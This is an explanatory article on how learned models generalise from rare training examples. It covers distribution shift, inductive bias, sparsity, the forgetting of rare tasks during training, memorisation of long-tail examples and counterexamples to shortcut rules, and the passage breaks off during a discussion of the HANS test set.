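# How learned models generalise from rare training examples to unfamiliar inputs

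## What it means to generalise from rare examples

Machine learning fits a model to examples so that it can be used on inputs that were not among them. Training an image classifier, for instance, means adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match the labels on a set of photographs, so that it can then label new ones. Researchers call success on new inputs generalisation. It is easy when the new inputs resemble the training examples, and harder when training included only a handful of relevant examples, or none.

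### Training and test distributions

The training distribution is the process that produces the training examples, including how often it produces each kind. The test distribution produces the inputs on which people later use or judge the model. Classical learning theory assumes that the two are the same, and *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) sets out what follows from that assumption. The loss ℓ(z, θ) measures how badly a model with weights θ does on example z. We want to know the expected loss over the whole distribution, but we can compute only the average loss over n training examples. For well-behaved losses and any weights fixed in advance, the two differ by an amount of order 1/√n or less. Further arguments extend this to weights chosen by training. With enough data, then, a model that does well on its training examples also does well on new ones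 from the same source.

This guarantee concerns average performance, which rare cases barely affect. If one input in a thousand is of some unusual kind, a model that gets all of them wrong loses only a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. György and colleagues explain that this does little harm while the frequencies hold, because an example too rare to appear in training is also unlikely to appear in the test. It becomes a problem when the frequencies change. They propose aiming for exact learning, which judges a model by its performance on its worst input instead of its average performance. They want it for deductive reasoning, where the rules determine a right answer to every well-formed question, but grant that it is unattainable in tasks such as image recognition, where only data define the answer.

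### How the two can differ

The mildest way test data can differ from training data is in the proportions of its groups. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, describes data as a mixture of groups, each with its own fixed distribution, that training and test combine with different weights. If every test group also occurs in training, this is called subpopulation shift. On one of the datasets, a classifier that identifies land use from satellite images reached 55.3% accuracy on images from the Americas and 32.8% on images from Africa, so its overall score depends on how many of each the test contains. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) gives an example where the cause is easier to see. CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, contains very few blond men, and classifiers trained on it to recognise blond hair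 typically learn to use being a man as a clue that the hair is not blond. This is a shortcut, an unintended rule that works on most training examples but fails when conditions change.

A test can also combine familiar features in ways that training never did. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, use Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds against water or land backgrounds, and leave one of the four pairings, waterbirds on land, out of training. Ordinary training gives the missing pairing a probability of zero. They instead assume that the probability of an image, given its attributes, is built from a sum of separate terms, one for the bird and one for the background. The terms for waterbird on land can then be found by taking those for landbird on land, subtracting those for landbird on water, and adding those for waterbird on water. Under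 this assumption, a model that fits the three seen groups perfectly also has the right distribution for the fourth, and a correction step after training turns this into a usable classifier. They also prove that the method extends only to pairings that can be derived from the seen ones in this way. If training had contained only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, neither missing pairing could be derived. Without some such assumption, the seen groups determine nothing about the unseen one. *AnyGoal* (2026) makes this point about world models, which predict how an environment will respond to an action. Models that agree on everything in training may still disagree on new combinations.

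Other inputs come from outside anything seen in training. In a tumour-detection dataset from WILDS, the training slides come from three hospitals and the test slides from another, so quirks of staining that helped in training may mislead the model. Koh and colleagues concede that this case is not sharply separate from one where only the proportions of groups change, since a test group may be present in training at a very low frequency. Geometry does not give a sharper boundary. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue that in datasets with more than about 100 dimensions, a new input almost surely never falls inside the convex hull of the training data, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every training point. A definition based on the convex hull would therefore count an ordinary test photograph as outside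 past experience, just like a bizarre one. It is more useful to define an out-of-distribution (OOD) input as one of a kind that training contained rarely or not at all.

All of this applies only while the right answer for a given case stays the same. When a hospital revises its treatment protocols, patients with the same features may have different outcomes than before. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) classes this as concept shift. A rule that fit the old records perfectly is then wrong, and generalising better from those records would not fix it.

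### Three senses of "rare"

A class that makes up 1% of a dataset has ten examples if the dataset has a thousand entries, and a hundred thousand if it has ten million. Weiss's 2004 survey, *Mining with Rarity*, uses this contrast to distinguish a small share from a small absolute number, which cause different problems. With very few examples, a learner has too little data to find a pattern. For instance, it cannot trace the boundary of a region from a single point inside it.

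A pattern that makes up a small share of the data can be hard to learn even when it has many examples, because more common patterns hide it. In Weiss's example from supermarket records, food processors and cooking pans seldom sell, so a program that reports only frequent pairings will miss that people who buy one tend to buy the other. If the analyst lowers the frequency threshold enough to include this pair, the program also reports so many chance pairings of common goods that the pair is hard to find. Collecting more data from the same source adds examples of the rare pattern but doesn't increase its share.

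Rare examples differ from examples that are completely absent from training, and complete absence is surprisingly hard to arrange. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) includes a clean case, in which a language model is trained from scratch on TinyStories, a corpus of GPT-4-generated stories that should contain essentially no typing errors. Any typo at test time is therefore new to the model. The model also reads one character at a time, so a typo cannot change how the text splits into units. Nobody can be so sure that an input is new to the large models in general use, because their training data are so broad.

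Those models also learn in several rounds, and an example may be common in one and missing from another. In pretraining, the first round, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large, mixed collection. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. Each round can have its own data and loss, as György and colleagues note. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), broad pretraining increases coverage, but it can also make a model look robust merely because the test resembles the pretraining data.

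In reinforcement learning, a model, usually called an agent, acts in an environment and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the data distribution as jointly produced by the agent's policy and its environment, so a situation can be rare simply because the agent's behaviour seldom leads to it. A prompt is the text that a user gives to a trained model. It doesn't change the model's weights, but the model can still learn a task from examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning.

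### Why the data alone cannot settle the matter

Suppose a neural network learns to tell photos of cats from photos of dogs, and the top-left pixel is red in every training photo. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) use this toy case in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* to show how little the training data determine what the network will do when that pixel is yellow. Let x be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let y be 0 for a red pixel and 1 for a yellow one. The intended rule outputs x. Another rule outputs x XOR y, which is 1 when exactly one of x and y is 1. The two rules agree on every photo with a red pixel, but when the pixel is yellow, the second rule calls every cat a dog and every dog a cat.

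A million more photos with red pixels would not help to choose between the two rules, and a network can reportedly represent either one about equally easily. Nobody seriously expects a real classifier to fail like this, but the classical theorems cannot explain why it doesn't, because they assume that training and test inputs come from the same distribution.

The puzzle is older than machine learning. In 1946 the philosopher Nelson Goodman defined "grue" as, roughly, green until some future date and blue thereafter. Every green emerald found so far is equally good evidence that emeralds are green and that they are grue. Goodman argued that which word seems simpler depends on the language one grew up with. To people raised with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue first, green later), "green" would be the contrived word that needs a date in its definition.

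A learner therefore needs some basis besides the data for choosing between generalisations, called an inductive bias. In a 1995 survey, Gordon and Desjardins quote Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of it as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples. Every learner has one, since without it no amount of data would support a conclusion about a new input.

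The ambiguity also appears in trained networks. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, trained a small language model on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. These strings obey two rules: the counts match, and no a follows a b. The researchers then gave the model openings that break the ordering rule, such as "abaa", which have zero probability in training, and checked whether it still completed them with matching counts. It did so 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 training runs, compared with zero before training. The training loss doesn't reward this, so they attribute it to inductive bias. They also trained two more models with an extra loss term, one on helpful data and the other on misleading data. All three models reached the same minimal test loss but differed widely on the rule-breaking openings. A separate proof, for prompts that are very improbable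 but not impossible, shows that two models can have almost the same test loss even though only one of them can learn in context.

Such effects are easy to find in toy grammars, but *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports the same pattern in practical systems, including those for medical imaging, clinical risk prediction and language processing. Predictors that scored equally well on held-out data behaved very differently in deployment.

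### Sparsity as an answer

Aaronson and colleagues propose preferring rules that depend on few features, which would favour the intended rule. Call a rule k-sparse if it uses at most k of the n features of the input. Their main theorem is that if the true rule is k-sparse, then after roughly (d + k log n)/ε training examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, every k-sparse rule that fits them all will with high probability be wrong on at most a fraction ε of test inputs. Here d measures how flexible the rules are once the k features are chosen, and the k log n term accounts for the extra examples needed to find out which features matter. The test distribution may differ from the training distribution in any way, provided the two match on the features that either the true rule or the learned rule uses. Neither rule depends on the remaining features, so the two rules disagree equally often under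 both distributions, and the usual bound for identical training and test distributions still applies.

If we treat "cat or dog" and "pixel colour" as two features, setting k to 1 excludes the XOR rule because it needs both. Setting k to 2 allows the rule, which fits the training photos perfectly, but the theorem gives no guarantee about it because pixel colour differs between training and test.

The account assumes that the world is already divided into meaningful features, and I think this leaves it open to a new form of Goodman's objection. If the features were y and "x XOR y", the wrong rule would depend on one feature and the right rule on two. Another version of the account replaces "few features" with "few directions in the space of inputs", so it doesn't depend on a particular choice of axes, but the objection still applies because XOR is not a change of axes.

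A second version of the theorem allows the relevant features to be less common in training than in the test, but the bound on the number of examples needed is then larger. If some kind of input makes up 20% of the test and 0.2% of training, the bound grows about a hundredfold. If training never contains that kind of input, the bound is infinite. More data can make up for a small share, but complete absence is harmless only when the missing features are ones that neither rule uses.

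Another test of the idea used census records. A simple linear classifier was trained on 81,451 Californians to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then tested on 58,797 Texans. A penalty controlled how many of its 711 input columns it used. Balanced accuracy in Texas peaked at 86.8% with about 102 columns and fell to 77.3% with about 702. Accuracy on held-out Californians only changed from 87.5% to 87.6%, so the drop could not have been predicted from the Californian scores. Using too few columns also reduced accuracy in Texas, to 81.7% with eight. The paper claims only an association, because it compares the two states one feature at a time, whereas the theorem concerns the joint distribution of the relevant features, and nobody knows which features the true rule uses. The theorem also does not show that neural networks prefer sparse rules.

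### What can become of a rare example

Suppose we now add one photo of a cat with a yellow top-left pixel, labelled as a cat, to the training set. This photo is a counterexample to the XOR rule, meaning a training example that the unintended rule gets wrong and the intended rule gets right. Adding it could still have several outcomes for a network that had been tending towards XOR.

The network may adjust to the photo but lose the adjustment as training on thousands of red-pixel photos changes the same weights, an effect called interference. It may store the photo as an exception and keep the XOR rule for everything else. It may learn to ignore pixel colour, the general rule its makers wanted. Or it may generalise too widely and classify any photo with a yellow pixel as a cat. The network classifies red-pixel photos correctly in every case, so only tests on yellow-pixel photos can distinguish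 these outcomes.

| Fate of the example | The same photo | A new cat, yellow pixel | A new dog, yellow pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwritten | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Stored as an exception | right | wrong | wrong |
| Taken as evidence for the general rule | right | right | right |
| Generalised too widely | right | right | wrong |

Testing the model on the rare example itself detects only the overwriting. Testing it on new yellow-pixel cats would still not distinguish the intended rule from "yellow means cat", because both rules give the same answer on those images.

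Weiss describes similar outcomes in the decision trees and rule-based classifiers of his time, which divide the inputs into regions and give each a label. These learners miss some rare cases altogether. They give others a small region of their own, but small regions are unreliable. In a study of thirty real-world datasets, the vast majority of errors fell in them. One cause is a bias towards the broadest description that fits the examples, which works well for common cases but overgeneralises from rare ones.

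Discarding small regions to remove errors also removes genuine rare cases. By one standard test, with two equally common classes, a region needs at least seven training examples to be statistically significant at the 99% level, so a rare case with three examples fails. Deleting every small region raised the overall error rate. A learner often cannot distinguish a true exception from a wrong label when it has only one odd example. If its designers make it generalise less readily so that it keeps the true exceptions, it will also create regions for the wrong labels.

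## How a rare example is retained during training and reused later

After each batch of examples, a neural network's training procedure calculates the gradient of the loss, which measures how the loss would change with each weight, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. An adjustment made for a rare example is of lasting use only if updates from common examples don't undo it before the next example of its kind arrives.

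Whether a network retains a rare example depends partly on the network's size. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) investigate why large models learn tasks that smaller ones never learn from the same data, even when the smaller ones can represent the solution. They study this first in a model simple enough to analyse exactly, and then in language models.

### Which features fit into a small network

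The simple model learns a mixture of tasks, each of which makes up some share π of the training examples. Each task is to predict several numbers, and each number depends on a different direction in the input, which Huang and colleagues call a feature. A feature's strength λ is the average squared error that leaving it out adds on its own task. A network of width N compresses the input to N numbers, and a separate output layer for each task predicts from them. The tasks share no features, so the network has room for N features in total.

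Leaving out a feature costs λ on each example of its task, and those examples are a share π of the data. The cost to the overall loss is therefore

u = πλ

which Huang and colleagues call the feature's utility. They prove that the overall loss is lowest when the network keeps the N features with the highest utility.

Suppose one task makes up 95% of the data and another 5%, and each has five features with strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and 1/25. The middle column below ranks the features by strength multiplied by their task's share of the data. The right-hand column shows the ranking if the rare task's share rises to 12%.

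| Rank | Rare task at 5% | Rare task at 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | common task, feature 1 (0.950) | common task, feature 1 (0.880) |
| 2 | common task, feature 2 (0.238) | common task, feature 2 (0.220) |
| 3 | common task, feature 3 (0.106) | **rare task, feature 1 (0.120)** |
| 4 | common task, feature 4 (0.059) | common task, feature 3 (0.098) |
| 5 | **rare task, feature 1 (0.050)** | common task, feature 4 (0.055) |
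| 6 | common task, feature 5 (0.038) | common task, feature 5 (0.035) |
| 7 | **rare task, feature 2 (0.013)** | **rare task, feature 2 (0.030)** |

When the rare task makes up 5% of the training examples, its strongest feature ranks fifth, so only a network of width 5 or more learns anything about the task. A network of width 4 learns the common task's four strongest features, the fourth of which accounts for about 4% of that task's error. Replacing that fourth feature with the rare one would remove 68% of the rare task's error, but the overall loss would be higher because the rare task has so few examples. When the rare task's share is 12%, its strongest feature ranks third and a network of width 3 learns it.

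More data in the same proportions would not change the ranking, so a network too narrow for the rare task stays too narrow however long it trains. To check this, Huang and colleagues trained networks of six widths on 32 tasks for a million steps, ten times as long as usual. On the tasks that did not fit, the networks' error stayed about as high as if they had always guessed the average.

In theory, a network of width N should learn exactly the N most frequent tasks when every task has one feature and all the strengths are equal. In tests of 17 widths between 1 and 64, the boundary between learned and unlearned tasks matched this prediction to within the spacing between the widths. When the tasks also differed in complexity, meaning how many features share a task's signal, frequency alone no longer predicted the order of learning. Some networks learned the third feature of the rarest and most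 complex task before the weaker features of more frequent tasks.

### The update-and-forget loop

The ranking describes the best a network of a given width can do, but not how the network learns to do it when a rare task appears once in hundreds of steps.

A network retains what it learns from rare examples partly because common tasks stop changing its weights once it has learned them. Huang and colleagues prove that the size of the common tasks' combined gradient is at most 2√(μδ), where μ is the utility of the strongest common feature and δ is the total utility of the common-task features that the network has not yet captured. The gradient therefore shrinks to zero as δ does. In the 5% example, a network of width 6 has room for all five common features and the strongest rare one. Once it has learned the common features, examples of the common task no longer move its weights, so what it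 learns about the rare task stays in place.

A network of width 4 never retains the rare feature. A rare example moves one of the network's four directions away from the common task's fourth feature and towards the rare feature. The common examples that follow move it back, because the common feature has the higher utility. By the time the next rare example arrives, almost nothing remains of the earlier update. Huang and colleagues call this an update-and-forget loop.

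They work out its speed for the smallest possible case, a single neuron and two tasks with one feature each. The neuron's weights point in some direction, at an angle θ from the common feature towards the rare one. When θ is small, each common update multiplies it by about 1 − 2η, where η is the learning rate, or step size. After G common updates in a row, the fraction of θ that remains is about

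e^(−2ηG)

With a learning rate η of 0.01, 19 common updates leave 68% of the angle θ, 100 leave about 13%, and 1,000 leave practically nothing. A rare update multiplies θ by about 1 + 2η, a 2% increase, so it cannot make up for 19 common ones. If the network has a second neuron, each neuron learns one task and the tasks no longer compete.

To separate the effect of forgetting from that of rarity, Huang and colleagues withheld the rare task for a fixed number of steps and then put all the missed examples into a single batch. This kept the rare task at roughly 0.06% of the data however long the gap. With gaps of 1,280 steps, narrow networks learned some of the rare task at each injection and lost nearly all of it before the next, while wide networks kept enough to build on. Longer gaps reduced how much networks of every width had learned by the end of training, but the reduction was far larger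 in narrow ones. Two datasets with identical proportions can therefore give different results depending on how the rare examples are spaced, which the utility formula does not account for.

### Rare tasks in language-model training

Real text isn't neatly divided into tasks, and it is hard to count how often any one task occurs. Huang and colleagues therefore invented two tasks and added them to the pretraining of OLMo, an open family of language models. They trained models with about 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters (weights) on up to 210 billion tokens, the small units into which a language model divides text.

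Both tasks used 100 tokens picked at random, each with a hidden value from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, each instance had two of these tokens, then a third that marked whether the first had the lower value. One training instance was "address analyze pony", with "pony" standing for "true". In the modular addition task, the third token was the one whose value equalled the sum of the other two modulo 100. Each task had 10,000 instances, and the researchers kept half of them for testing, so a model that merely stored the training half would fail on the rest.

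The frequency of the injected tasks ranged from 7.8 × 10⁻³ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸. For the comparison task, a frequency of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ meant one instance in a batch of about four million tokens. A full run of 50,000 batches would then contain 50,000 instances, with each training pair appearing about ten times. At the lowest frequency, one instance would appear every ten batches, and each pair would appear about once in the run.

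Larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies than smaller ones did, as measured by both training loss and accuracy on the held-out instances. On modular addition, only the larger models trained at the higher frequencies showed "grokking", a delayed change from memorising the training pairs to answering new ones correctly. The researchers also found evidence inside the models that they had learned a general rule from the rare examples. In one that had learned the comparison task, a single direction in the first layer encoded the order of all 100 tokens. In 96% of cases, swapping two inputs' values along that direction changed the answer as the rule predicts.

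Model size seems to affect how well a model eventually learns a task only when the task is rare enough. To test whether smaller models just learn more slowly and would catch up, Huang and colleagues compared models at the point where they did equally well on ordinary text. At frequencies between 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ and 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, models of all sizes had about the same loss on the comparison task, so size affected only how fast they learned. At 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, the smaller models stopped improving one after another while the larger ones continued to improve.

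Spacing had an effect here too, though a smaller one. When the researchers injected 100 instances every 100 batches instead of one in every batch, the models ended with a higher loss on the task. Shorter gaps made almost no difference.

The evidence on interference is less direct. Huang and colleagues chose the first-layer neurons most involved in the comparison task and measured the cosine similarity between the current batch's gradient and the gradient of the whole task (1 means they point the same way, 0 that they are unrelated). On batches with injected instances, the similarity was 0.08 ± 0.02 in the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.04 ± 0.04 in the 300-million one. They then measured the similarity for only the part of the gradient that came from ordinary text. In the 1-billion model it was almost exactly zero (0.00008 ± 0.02), so ordinary text had almost no effect on the task. In the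 20-million model it was 0.10 ± 0.09, which they attributed to random collisions. Because that figure is positive, ordinary text was not consistently pushing these neurons away from the task. It moved them strongly and erratically, which fits the idea of interference but shows it less clearly than the decay between injections in the simple model.

Huang and colleagues regard the language-model results as supporting evidence, not a complete account of why size helps, because larger models can also represent more and may learn more from each example. The study did not cover larger language models or models trained on far more data than is usual for their size. It used frequencies near those of tasks that OLMo does learn, so results may differ at more extreme frequencies. It also varied only the frequency of the injected tasks, because the complexity of a natural task is hard to define. A larger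 model is not always the best remedy, since showing the rare task more often may be cheaper. In the worked example, raising the task's share from 5% to 12% has the same effect as adding two units of width.

### When facts compete for space

Each injected task had thousands of instances that followed one rule. Isolated facts have no such rule, and competition for the model's capacity can be stronger when it learns them. For *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text and trained models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on the mixture. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. The researchers counted a fact as memorised if the model completed a sentence about it correctly.

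A model with 70 million parameters, trained on a mix of text that included 320,000 biographies, memorised almost nothing from them when they made up a quarter of the mix or less. Its accuracy began to rise once their share passed about 30%. At a share of 20%, accuracy stayed near zero even when each biography appeared about 3,000 times during training. Larger models began to memorise the biographies at smaller shares.

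The biographies made up a fifth of the training mix, but each person's biography made up less than one part in a million. Knowing one invented person's employer doesn't help predict the next person's, so the model has to store each fact individually. The relevant share is therefore that of each item the model must learn separately, which may be much smaller than its source dataset's share of the mix. Gu and colleagues found similar thresholds when they replaced the biographies with exercises in calculating the slope of a line, so the effect is not confined to isolated facts.

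Their explanation compares the model to someone packing a knapsack. Each unit of capacity goes to the data where it reduces the overall loss most, and below the threshold that is always the web text. This is close to the utility ranking, but it describes only the best possible model of a given capacity and doesn't involve forgetting. So when a model fails to learn the biographies, we can't tell from that alone whether it kept forgetting them or never stored them because using the capacity for web text reduced the loss more. When the researchers discarded some of the biographies at random, each remaining one appeared more often and the model memorised more people in total.

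### Why memorising a single example can help

When a training set contains only one example of some kind, a network cannot combine it with others to find a rule, but it can still store the answer. Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a learner sometimes has to store answers this way to get close to the lowest possible error, although textbooks usually treat this as overfitting.

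Feldman defines a training example's memorisation score as the probability that a network trained on the whole dataset gives the example its training label, minus the same probability for a network trained without that example. If the first probability is 95% and the second is 10%, the score is 0.85. In that case, the label was hard to predict from the rest of the data, and the network learned it from the example itself.

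Suppose the data consist of many subpopulations, such as bird species photographed from various angles, and that a few are common while most are rare. Such a distribution has a "long tail", and a dataset of n photos drawn from it will include some subpopulations exactly once. One of these may have a true frequency of about 1/n, in which case more photos like it will probably appear in a test set of similar size, and memorising its label will help classify them. Another may be an outlier that will never appear again, so memorising its label is useless. A single photo of each is not enough to distinguish the two cases, so the learner has to memorise both or risk missing the useful one. In a long-tailed distribution, the subpopulations with frequencies near 1/n add up to a sizeable part of the data, so missing them all would considerably reduce accuracy.

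Feldman's theorem puts a price on this:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (expected number of one-off examples that the learner gets wrong)

Here τ is the average true frequency of a subpopulation, given that it appeared exactly once in the n training examples. Feldman calculates it for 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations, where the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. He finds that τ is about 0.47/n and that about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. A learner that does not memorise these examples and instead guesses among ten equally common classes will get nine tenths of them wrong. Multiplying 0.17, 0.9 and 0.47 gives an extra error of about 7 percentage points, on top of the 15% or so that no learner could avoid.

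The same reasoning applies to some wrong labels. If a mislabelled photo is the only one of its kind, the learner should still store its label, because that label is the most likely to be right given the available data. Memorising the mistake may do harm when the dataset has many similar photos with the correct label, since they are evidence that the label is wrong. The same reasoning may also explain why the classifiers in Weiss's survey did worse without their small regions.

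The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that the learner cannot predict a subpopulation's label before seeing an example from it. If related data make the label predictable, memorisation is unnecessary. The second, which Feldman calls coupling, is that memorising one photo's label also affects the network's predictions for other photos in the same subpopulation. Without coupling, memorising a photo would help only with that exact photo, which is very unlikely to come up again. Feldman shows that coupling holds for linear classifiers in high dimensions if the subpopulations are different enough from each other, and considers it likely for deep networks. The memorisation score does not measure coupling, so a photo can score 0.85 whether or not memorising it affects predictions for the rest of its subpopulation.

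### Evidence from image classifiers

Computing the scores as defined would mean retraining a network many times without each example in turn, or millions of runs for a dataset of 50,000. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated them with fewer runs. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, giving each network a random 70% of the training data. For each photo, they could then compare the networks trained with it to those trained without it.

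About 32% of the training photos had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. Removing all of them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random, a modest difference for a third of the dataset. The evidence that individual memorised photos help with particular test photos is more convincing. Feldman and Zhang found 1,641 pairs in which a memorised training photo raised the chance of a correct answer on a test photo by at least 15 percentage points. These pairs involved 1,462 test photos, or 2.92% of the test set. For 1,298 of these test photos, only one training photo had so large an effect. In most pairs, the two photos looked alike.

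Other removal experiments give mixed results. *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) likewise found that, for image models trained without labels, removing the most memorised images harmed later performance more than removing random ones. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) ranked ImageNet photos by their estimated influence on the network's own answer to them, a quantity close to the memorisation score, and found that removing the lowest-ranked photos did more damage than removing the highest-ranked. The two results can both be true, because the second study compared the highest-ranked photos with the lowest-ranked rather than with random ones. Memorised photos can be more useful than an average photo but less useful than the most typical ones, especially as the top of the ranking includes photos with apparently wrong labels.

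A more basic objection is that the score may not isolate memorisation. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) measures how well a network can predict randomly assigned labels, which no general pattern could help it do. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, this measure did not correlate with Feldman and Zhang's scores. The paper argues that their score measures generalisation instead, because it depends on whether the other examples are enough to predict the label. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), also considers it unclear how far the theoretical settings apply to typical datasets. The paired photos are good evidence that single examples can help with similar ones, for a few per cent of the test set, but they give no reason to think that more memorisation is better in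 general.

### Combining memories that never occurred together

In Feldman's account, a stored example helps only with inputs that resemble it. In *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2026) ask whether a model can also combine two stored examples to handle an input that resembles neither.

The analysis begins with a linear model whose inputs each have d features, most of them 0 and a few either +1 or −1. Some features occur often, but most are very rare. The label is a weighted sum of the features plus random noise with standard deviation σ, and the learner has to find the weights from n examples. Because d is much larger than n, many sets of weights fit the training data equally well. Gradient descent that starts from zero converges to the one with the smallest sum of squares, known as the minimum-norm solution. This inductive bias gives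 a weight of zero to any feature absent from training.

A model can learn the right weight for a feature that occurs only once in training. Most training examples contain only common features, and these examples determine the weights of those features. In an example with exactly one rare feature, the rare feature's weight is then the only unknown. If the common features contribute 3 to the label and the label is 5, the rare feature must contribute 2.

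When a label is noisy, it is off by about σ, and the whole error goes into the rare feature's weight. Suppose a test input contains t features that each occurred once in training, in separate examples. Their errors are independent, so their variances add, and the expected squared error from these features is about σ²t, ignoring logarithmic factors. With σ = 0.1 and three such features, the expected squared error is about 0.03. It doesn't matter that the three never occurred together in training, because a linear model adds their contributions.

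The method fails if two rare features each appear only once, in the same example, because the label then determines only the sum of their weights. If the true weights are 3 and 1, the minimum-norm solution gives each feature a weight of 2, so the model is right about the pair but wrong by 1 about either feature on its own. The theorems therefore require frequencies to fall off steeply enough that few examples contain two rare features, and the version with noise requires a steeper fall. In simulations with 1,000 examples and 10,000 features, errors increased when the frequencies fell off more slowly.

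### Why architecture and weight decay decide the outcome

Neural networks do not automatically add up contributions as a linear model does. To find out when they can, Zhou and colleagues built a task from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Each input contained three images of digits, and the network had to predict the digits' sum. High digits were rare in training, with only 955 eights compared with 77,435 zeros. The number of nines varied from 100 to 550. Every test input contained an image of a nine that the network had not seen and two digits from 0 to 4, mostly in combinations absent from training.

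Three of the designs passed each image separately through a ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network. One then added the results together, one combined them with a trained linear layer, and one used a small two-layer network. A fourth design, called "cross-channel", processed the three images together, as if they were the colour channels of a single picture. The first three designs had test losses of roughly 0.5 to 2.3, and these losses fell as the number of nines increased. The cross-channel network's losses were roughly 10 to 18.

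In a second experiment, the researchers made the rare examples much rarer. They took ten characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, and gave each a value from 0 to 9. Each character image appeared in one of about 40,000 training inputs. The test inputs combined two of these characters with an ordinary digit. The researchers trained each design with and without strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights that discourages memorisation.

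| Design | Test loss, no weight decay | Test loss, strong weight decay | Training loss, no weight decay | Training loss, strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate images, addition | 0.176 | 2.874 | 0.0004 | 0.0245 |
| Separate images, linear layer | 0.166 | 1.554 | 0.0004 | 0.0505 |
| Separate images, two-layer network | 0.135 | 0.645 | 0.0010 | 0.0264 |
| Cross-channel | 22.967 | 23.651 | 0.0023 | 0.0375 |

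Memorisation is necessary to pass this test but not sufficient. The cross-channel network fitted its training data almost perfectly and still failed. It mixes the three images from the first layer on, so what it stores about a character depends on the two digits beside it. The other designs turn each image into features before combining them, so the network can still use a character's stored value when the character appears beside different digits.

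Weight decay matters because storing a one-off image lowers the average loss very little. If a network got all ten characters wrong by 5, its average training loss would rise by only about 0.006. A strong penalty on the weights needed to store them can easily outweigh that. Training loss stayed low with weight decay, so it gave little sign that test loss had risen by a factor of between 5 and 16 in the designs that kept the images separate. The comparison is imperfect because such a strong penalty affects everything the network learns, not just its memory of the ten characters.

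The test used the same ten character images as training, so it shows that networks can reuse stored images in new sums, but not that they can recognise the same character in different handwriting. Keeping the images separate also builds much of the solution into the network, most obviously in the design that adds up the outputs. The two-layer version had to learn how to combine the outputs and did slightly better.

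Each character appeared once in the dataset, but training went through the dataset 300 times, so the network was trained on each character 300 times, on average about 156 batches apart. A language model trained on most of its text only once, as Gu and colleagues' models were with web text, doesn't get this repetition and would have to retain a one-off example for the rest of training.

There is some evidence that language models can reuse rote memories too. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), a model first memorises associations between pairs of items using a token that stands for their relation, then learns through fine-tuning what that relation means. According to the paper, the model can then generalise from a single memorised association. Huang and colleagues suggest that during pretraining, a model cannot work out a rule from a few rare instances. They think it can at first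 only memorise something about them, and that the rule emerges later if these memories last long enough to accumulate.

Zhou and colleagues point out that memorisation can also do harm, for example when a rare feature happens to coincide with an unrelated one, or when its label is wrong. A network that memorises the exceptions to a shortcut can also keep using the shortcut when it would otherwise have had to give it up. A wrong label does more harm in a network that can combine memories, because the error enters every sum in which the mislabelled character appears. If the network stored each image in isolation, the error would spoil only one answer.

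## How a few counterexamples overturn a shortcut

Counterexamples help a network handle new inputs only if it learns the intended rule from them rather than just storing them as exceptions. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) found in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* that a very small share of counterexamples can be enough, but only in models with broad pretraining and only for some shortcuts.

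### The word-overlap shortcut

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. The answer is "entailment" if it does, "contradiction" if the hypothesis must be false, and "neutral" otherwise. MNLI, a standard training set for this task, has about 393,000 sentence pairs. Crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses for given premises. In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) suspect that these workers often saved effort by reusing the premise's words in entailed hypotheses. A model can therefore do well on MNLI with the shortcut of answering "entailment" whenever the premise contains all the hypothesis's words.

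*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test set for detecting whether a model assumes that one sentence implies another because they share the same words. For example, "The lawyer saw the actor" does not imply "The actor saw the lawyer". HANS merges "neutral" and "contradiction" into one label, "non-entailment", which is correct for half of its pairs, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%.

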